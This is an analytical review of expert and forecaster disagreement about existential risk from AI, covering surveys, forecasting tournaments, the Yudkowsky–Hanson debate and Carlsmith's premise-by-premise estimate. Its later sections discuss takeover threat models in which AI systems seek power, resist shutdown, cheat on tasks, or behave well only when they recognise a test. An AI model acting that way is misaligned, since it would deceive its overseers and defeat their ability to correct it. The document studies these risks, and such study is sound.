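Small changes in wording also change answers within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 round, to which 2,778 researchers responded. The median probability of disaster was 5% on the general question, but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent, because a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that many made up a number on the spot. Naming a cause may have helped them imagine the disaster. Adding a hundred-year limit left the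 median at 5%. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance above 10%.

The same thing happens with dates. In the 2024 round, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts says it does not fully understand it.

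Question wording and self-selection can affect the same result. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, with an added note that development goes ahead unimpeded. The median answer before anyone had spoken was in the range of 40–60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and we cannot tell how much of the difference from the AI Impacts result comes from that and how much from the note.

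Survey questions that require a number also hide the people who think nobody can give one, because in most surveys these people either drop out or guess. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk of catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%, and others considered the evidence very weak. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a third group, who answered that too little is known for an estimate.

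Professionals can also misread their own results. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others. The predicted share differs from the probability because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. So one cannot use the 23% to combine the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress into an overall risk.

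### The tournament of 2022

Surveys show what people believe, but not whether they would still believe it after hearing the other side. To find out, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers. Participants went through four stages:

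1. They made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and updated their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another.
4. Each team read the arguments of another team, and participants gave their final forecasts.

The organisers rewarded people for persuasive explanations as well as for forecasts. The final medians for AI were still far apart:

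| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and months of discussion hardly brought them closer. Individual forecasts of extinction through AI also varied widely. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

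The disagreement is hard to explain by superforecasters expecting less from AI, because those on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel expect faster progress than the experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expects AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028. The median expert expects this by 2030. The panel's superforecasters also give a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. They are not the same individuals as in 2022, but people with this kind of forecasting record can evidently expect fast progress and serious accidents, though extinction would be a far more extreme outcome.

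Superforecasters' short-range skill may not extend to 2100, and on the tournament's own short-range questions neither group proved clearly more accurate.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with the smaller study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which *Risk Analysis* published in 2025. Its 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question.

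By the end, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the worried estimate 167 times as high as the sceptical one. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

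Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted. They found moderate evidence against one of them, which was that the groups had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. The evidence was that participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. But the worried group spent much less time on the project, so more effort from them might have made a difference.

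Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the near future. If so, the disagreement should shrink as the 2020s pass. The question whose answer would do most to reduce it was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

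They also gave an example of how much a fairly good crux does for one person. A worried participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it does not, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two results, weighted by their chances, have to average out to where she started:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 22%, she would have a reason to lower her estimate today. By Bayes' rule, the figures imply that she thinks the reassuring event is about five times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one (25% against 5%). The event would be fairly strong evidence, but there is a four-in-five chance that it won't happen and she will end up slightly more worried.

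By the same arithmetic, two people should expect the answer to a question to bring their risk estimates closer only if they disagree about that answer. If both give an event the same chance of happening, they should expect the gap between their estimates after learning the outcome to be, on average, at least as large as it is now. Two people who make the same forecasts for 2030 but disagree about 2100 will probably still disagree in 2030.

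The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' strongest cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments seldom moved the sceptics, but many said real demonstrations would. Several topics often debated in public, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were weak cruxes.

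Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with median probabilities of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humanity as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This difference in timing is also why the groups' forecasts of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to surpass people in every respect, fewer AI systems to develop goals that could lead to extinction, and society to respond better. They also thought it would be harder for AI to kill everybody.

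Few of the sceptics thought the danger was negligible. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that risks of 1% and 25% should lead to the same policy.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of the last explanation, that the groups have different worldviews. Besides starting from different generalisations about history, the worried participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Such arguments magnify small disagreements. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, given the earlier ones, arrives at 25% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step a 25% chance arrives at 0.1%. These were the two groups' initial medians. The sceptics' distrust of long chains is reasonable, because an error in any step makes the result wrong. But the number of steps depends on who writes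 the argument down, and if a catastrophe could happen in several ways, multiplying along one path underestimates the total risk.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information than that they would simply follow their peers, but they could not distinguish the two explanations. Which one is right matters a great deal for interpreting agreement within either group.

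Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who disagreed strongly, and the worried participants came from effective-altruist circles, where such worry was normal. The study therefore tested persuasion on people with firm views, and an undecided engineer might have moved much further. Open Philanthropy funded the study, but this gives no obvious reason to distrust the main result, which would have disappointed a funder hoping to see sceptics converted.

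### Familiarity with the arguments

Participants in the collaboration understood each other, so ignorance cannot explain why they still disagreed. It may explain more of the disagreement among ordinary AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements.

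Field found that beliefs clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. These are average scores for some of the statements, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

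| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three professions almost agree about whether AI systems will come to protect themselves. They disagree much more about whether people could switch such a system off. But judging by the published percentages, the survey included only about eight safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded it. The two outlooks are also less distinct than they sound. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned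 about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew such terms were less likely to dismiss the risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

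In Field's data, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that AI risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. That is too weak to support Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the idea of rogue AI silly have little reason to learn its terminology.

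In a small experiment, Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would worry if someone explained the problem to them.

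Where people work may also affect their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but their employers also profit if investors believe in such growth.

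### Facts, forecasts and causes

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracts people's reasons from what they had already said in public instead of asking for them. It uses interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined their work. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement, and filled in premises that the speaker had left unsaid. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

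On existential risk, the method yielded 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for the points at which they were incompatible. They then set aside any disagreement that would vanish if the speakers settled a more basic one. Koçak and colleagues compared the basic disagreements that remained with how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments:

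| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes or forecasts. The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe almost certain, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun argues that capabilities will grow gradually and that good AI systems will counter bad ones. Yampolskiy answers that systems will modify themselves and that extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

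Values mattered much more when guests discussed friendship and romance with AI, where they accounted for a third of the disagreements, so the method can detect a dispute about values when there is one. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion about existential risk using a completely different method. This agreement gives the conclusion some support, since a podcast guest trying to impress an audience and a paid forecaster trying to be accurate have different reasons to hide their real views.

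Nearly one in five of the basic disagreements were about present facts, so these were less common than one might expect but not rare. Facts can also be hard to separate from causes. The claim "Today's models can be controlled" sounds factual but includes a theory of why the models behave as they do. One man chose all the guests, and Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons that people gave, which may not be the ones that convinced them. They did not judge which arguments are sound.

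### Averaging the two sides

People who see the same facts but start from different priors can be expected to disagree about causes and forecasts, and the studies fit that pattern. Their results would have looked much the same whether the worried or the sceptical were right, because either group could be right about a distant event and still fail to persuade the other.

The collaboration's final medians, 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, can be averaged in more than one way. The ordinary average is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives equal weight to equal ratios and comes to about 1.7% here. The ordinary average mostly reflects the worried group's number, because almost any small figure averaged with 20% comes to about 10%. The geometric mean gives the sceptics more influence, but one person can lower it sharply by answering one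 in a billion. We can't determine from the surveys or debates which average to use, or whether the two sides deserve equal weight.

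## Whose predictions about AI have come true?

One way to decide how much weight each side deserves is to check its earlier predictions. People tend to lump together three kinds: that AI would transform the world, that it would arrive by a certain date or improve at a certain speed, and that it would be catastrophic. Someone who foresaw AI's importance may have been wrong about its timing by decades, and someone who was right about both could still be wrong about catastrophe.

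### Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky

When Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022, Yudkowsky had begun to write that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and he gave examples starting with the nanotechnology forecast of 1999. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

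In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The Singularity Institute started work on a programming language called Flare for this purpose, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005, Yudkowsky was still describing the handful of brilliant programmers who would build the AI from his theory of intelligence. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on these designs, though he says he only skimmed some of the documents.

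In a debate with Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky expected takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, to take weeks or hours. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team has a few deep insights and, without much computing power, writes a program that is clever enough to reprogram itself and soon outstrips the rest of humanity. Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky thought that was too fast except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, but he expected growth of many orders of magnitude.

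Yudkowsky's reasons came mostly from biology. A person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, and people seem to differ from chimpanzees by only a modest change in design. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky inferred far too much from these facts. Even if ten million lines of code are enough to specify a system that can learn whatever a person can, computing power might still be the main obstacle to building it.

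Garfinkel also objects to how much Yudkowsky trusted his early arguments. By his own recollection, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the published case relied heavily on a sudden takeoff that many researchers have since come to doubt. In 2016 he emphasised "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Critics, including the AI researcher Rohin Shah, replied that the theorem implies little or nothing about how real AI systems will behave.

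Garfinkel grants that Yudkowsky would look better in a review that did not select for mistakes. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the post. A list of mistakes like this can show that someone has been badly wrong several times, but it can't show how often they are wrong, because nobody has counted the predictions that came true.

### The replies

One defender compared the examples from 1999 and 2001 to old school essays. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and the 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was only a guess. Another commenter answered that disowning a forecast does not remove it from the record. The relevance of the old forecasts to his current ones depends on whether he has changed how he makes them. He has since suggested, half-jokingly, that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such predictions.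 But he did so himself in his plan of January 2000, and his probabilities were badly overconfident.

The same defender pointed out that Yudkowsky still believes in a sudden takeoff and in the coherence arguments, so critics can argue that he is wrong but not that he is hiding a mistake. A forecast of what will happen once AI can improve itself also can't be proven wrong before then.

Another commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that anyone who develops original ideas will have a mixed record, while people who never make large claims have nothing to get wrong. The commenter added that hindsight makes it easy to underestimate how hard the arguments for AI risk were to invent, and would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually original without having unusually accurate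 probabilities. He added that the effective-altruist community had already decided to take AI seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

The difference matters to a donor because preventing an engineered pandemic can save humanity's future only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 99% chance that it will would remove almost all of the work's long-run value, while a 5% chance would remove almost none. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's outlook replied that donors should split their money among a few coherent worldviews, in which case the exact probabilities would matter less.

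Garfinkel later conceded that he had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, and that the post's main claim therefore lacked support. He said he would now either defend that claim properly or present the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability, and might drop the coherence arguments from the list. But he still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that pioneers deserve some extra deference but also some suspicion, since one way to be early is to believe something before the evidence justifies it.

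So there is good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but much less reason to discount the lower estimates that people such as Garfinkel worked out for themselves.

### The debate with Hanson

A fairer test is to score every clear prediction in one document. In 2023, a LessWrong contributor did this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* for the collected debate, more than 700 pages written between 2008 and 2013. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast takeoff in a single place.

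| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looked better in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| What will come first? | AI | Computer copies of human brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
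| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |

The reviewer gave Hanson a small lead overall and attributed it to his method. Hanson relied on economic ideas that had already yielded successful predictions, such as that new technologies begin in many styles and converge on one. Yudkowsky reasoned from human evolution and skull size, and his conclusions about computing power were mostly wrong. He had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

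Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged the debate differently. Some thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and two language models cannot simply pool their knowledge. Others replied that programmers do merge related models by averaging their parameters, and that hobbyists train small models on the output of large ones. Another commenter thought Hanson's outlook was incompatible with the success of deep learning, because Hanson had admired Cyc and expected each skill to need its own engineering.

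Yudkowsky and Hanson had also been vague enough in their debate that they could later remember their predictions too favorably. Yudkowsky recalled arguing to Hanson that a general design would master many fields, since people have no special brain region for designing cars, and he thought GPT-3 had vindicated him. The reviewer could not find the remark about cars in the collection.

As of 2026, Hanson's point about computing power has held up. Nobody has built anything comparable to a leading model in a basement. Human knowledge has mattered too, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without studying any human games, as evidence that AI could do without such knowledge. Go was a poor guide, because the most general systems were trained on human writing.

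We still don't know whether one AI will rapidly pull far ahead of the rest, the question that mattered most to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies are advancing with similar models, as Hanson expected, but they also use those models to help develop the next ones. If that let one company's AI pull far ahead within weeks, Yudkowsky would be right about the speed of takeoff, although he expected it to start with a small team in a basement.

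A clear winner on takeoff would not settle the argument about catastrophe. The reviewer reported that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1%. A commenter replied that, as far as he could remember, Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. Another noted that Hanson may not consider AI replacing people to be doom. If so, much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what counts as a disaster.

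### Scoring the tournament of 2022

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided such quarrels by fixing their questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gave the first results in September 2025. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

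Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
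| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives likelihood ratios. The experts thought the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so it favours the experts' view of AI progress by that factor. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now assign a probability of about 79% to the experts' view and 21% to the superforecasters'.

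All four results came about mainly because language models improved faster than people expected. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would treat the results as independent and so double count the evidence. The right figure is somewhere between a single ratio and 65 to 1, and probably much nearer the low end.

A ratio compares two forecasters but does not show whether either was any good. For that, many researchers use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an event that happens counted as 1. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. On the Olympiad, the calculation is:

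- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

Answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the experts' forecast was very poor even though it won this comparison. A sound forecaster can score this badly when a single unlikely event happens.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's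 forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

The experts' greater accuracy about AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

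### From a medal to extinction

It is tempting to conclude that the AI experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Someone who trusted both groups equally could average their medians for extinction through AI by 2100, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and get about 1.7%. If the whole advantage from the Olympiad carried over, the new weights would give:

0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% ≈ 2.4%

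Even someone who disregarded the superforecasters' view entirely would arrive at only 3%. The tournament's results therefore don't support the estimates of 20% or more that the most worried groups report.

There are also good reasons not to carry the whole advantage over to predictions about extinction. An Olympiad medal shows that AI can solve hard mathematical problems. Extinction would also require that AI systems pursue harmful goals, that people fail to stop them, and that the systems are able to kill everyone. Like the chatbots that alarmed Hinton and Bengio, the medal is much stronger evidence about how soon AI will become more capable than about how dangerous it will be, though faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

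The institute also looked for a direct connection by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and comparing their long-range forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and the forecasts for each long-range risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This analysis could have missed a real connection, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants' scores were close together. Still, the tournament doesn't show that accurate forecasters are more or less worried about AI than other forecasters.

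One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09. People who give dramatic events low probabilities gain very little each time nothing happens, but lose heavily when something does. On extinction by 2100, humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of just 1.03.

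### Other forecasts of speed

Informed people also underestimated AI progress outside the tournament. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict future scores on benchmarks that included MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, progress far exceeded what AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus did best, and the superforecasters did worst. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

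Whichever order is right, both groups underestimated AI progress. Forecasters did so again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in mid-2022 thought AI would need years before it could write a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT appeared a few months later. The tournament also asked about MATH and MMLU, so its errors partly overlap with these and the contests don't each count as a separate failure. Still, the errors show that low forecasts of AI progress didn't deserve extra trust just because they sounded sober.

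Some people worried about AI have instead overestimated how quickly it would advance. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence in late 2027. When they compared the scenario with what happened in 2025, they found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later put the figure at "more like 75%". If the rest of the scenario slowed to these rates, superintelligence would arrive around mid-2029 at 65% or in late 2028 at 75%.

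That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, and publishing one's own misses is good practice. But the forecasters graded themselves, and they were predicting less than a year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament had to predict about three years ahead. The scenario's most important steps also come later. The slowdown may not be even, because the scenario has AI speeding up its own development. If that feedback proves weak, a small early delay could become a long one. The grades for 2025 also provide almost no evidence about whether AI would go on to kill nearly everyone, as it does in one version of the scenario.

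### The claim that the worried were right

In 2026, a journalist who had covered effective altruism argued that the AI safety community had often been right and that he had been wrong about it. He had attended one of the movement's conferences in 2015 and left worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract people from malaria and farm animals. Some people he met there later did influential work at AI companies and safety organisations. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks such institutions are bad at predicting upheavals, or have little reason to try.

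His admission carries some weight because he had publicly taken the other side. He also cites forecasts that can be checked. At the end of 2024, Cotra and another forecaster from the same circles predicted what AI would do in 2025. They did well, and their main error was underestimating revenue. But he now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds the field, and a few memorable people from a conference are a selected sample. Others with the same beliefs backed ideas that failed, as Yudkowsky did with Flare. The journalist himself mentions the extropians as an example of this sort of speculation going badly wrong.

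His critics mostly disputed how much good the community had done. One wrote that films such as *The Terminator* had made the danger familiar long ago, and that AI companies would have had commercial reasons to study safety anyway. Another said the community might have made matters worse by helping to start the race between those companies. But the first critic admitted to having been wrong about the technology, and said the community's success in predicting its course was a huge reason to think again.

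Neither of them claimed that the community had been proved right about catastrophe, and neither did the journalist. He says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would be hugely important, and he notes that the people he met disagreed about how dangerous it was. Foreseeing the importance of AI was an achievement, and it counts against anyone who dismissed the subject as science fiction. It does not help to decide between people who fear superhuman AI and people who look forward to it, because the extropians who expected AI to make them immortal foresaw its importance just as early.

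## Can the case for AI catastrophe be tested?

A good forecasting record doesn't remove the need to examine the argument for catastrophe itself. People can already gather evidence on some of its steps, but evidence on others may appear only when it is too late to act.

### The premises

Most versions of the argument need five premises:

1. People build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
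2. These systems pursue goals, which means that they make plans and carry them out.
3. Some of their goals differ from what people want.
4. Such systems try to gain control, because power helps with almost any goal, and they are able to get it.
5. People fail to correct them in time.

If all five are true, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The evidence available today bears mostly on the first three:

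| Premise | Observable now? |
|---|---|
| Capability | Partly. AI systems rival the best people in some fields, but nobody has shown this for every field that brings power. |
| Goals | Yes, in the sense that AI agents already carry out plans lasting days. |
| Conflict with people's aims | In limited cases, such as systems that cheat on their tasks. |
| Gaining control | Only as break-ins to particular computers, not as lasting power over people. |
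| Failure to correct | No. As far as anyone knows, nobody has lost control of a system for good. |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a similar argument into separate claims. One is that some systems will have situational awareness, meaning they will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. If this is true, tests of the other claims may be less reliable, because a system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

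### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The first premise concerns systems that combine high capability, planning and "strategic awareness", meaning that they understand what they would gain from having power.

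| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Overall risk if this figure were ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 5.9% |
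| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The product is the probability that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Adding ten percentage points raises the product more when the starting figure is low. Going from 40% to 50% raises it by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. No single change of this size changes the risk much. But if every figure were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the risk would be 12.7%, and if every figure were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%, about an eighth as much.

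Carlsmith found the argument weakest at its third and fifth premises, to which he gave his lowest figures. On the third, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceived its testers. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

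Carlsmith also warned readers not to put much weight on the result. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he entered low and high figures for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Rohin Shah filled in his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. The two men's results are close, but they used the same six premises, so any fault in how Carlsmith divided up the problem would affect both results.

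### Objections to multiplying

A chain of premises covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, since people might, for example, build such systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. Three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, would bring the total risk to about 14%.

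Nate Soares objected that it may be more natural to treat the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar objection. The reviewer would rather start from the goal of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads people to underestimate the risk. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he considered far too confident.

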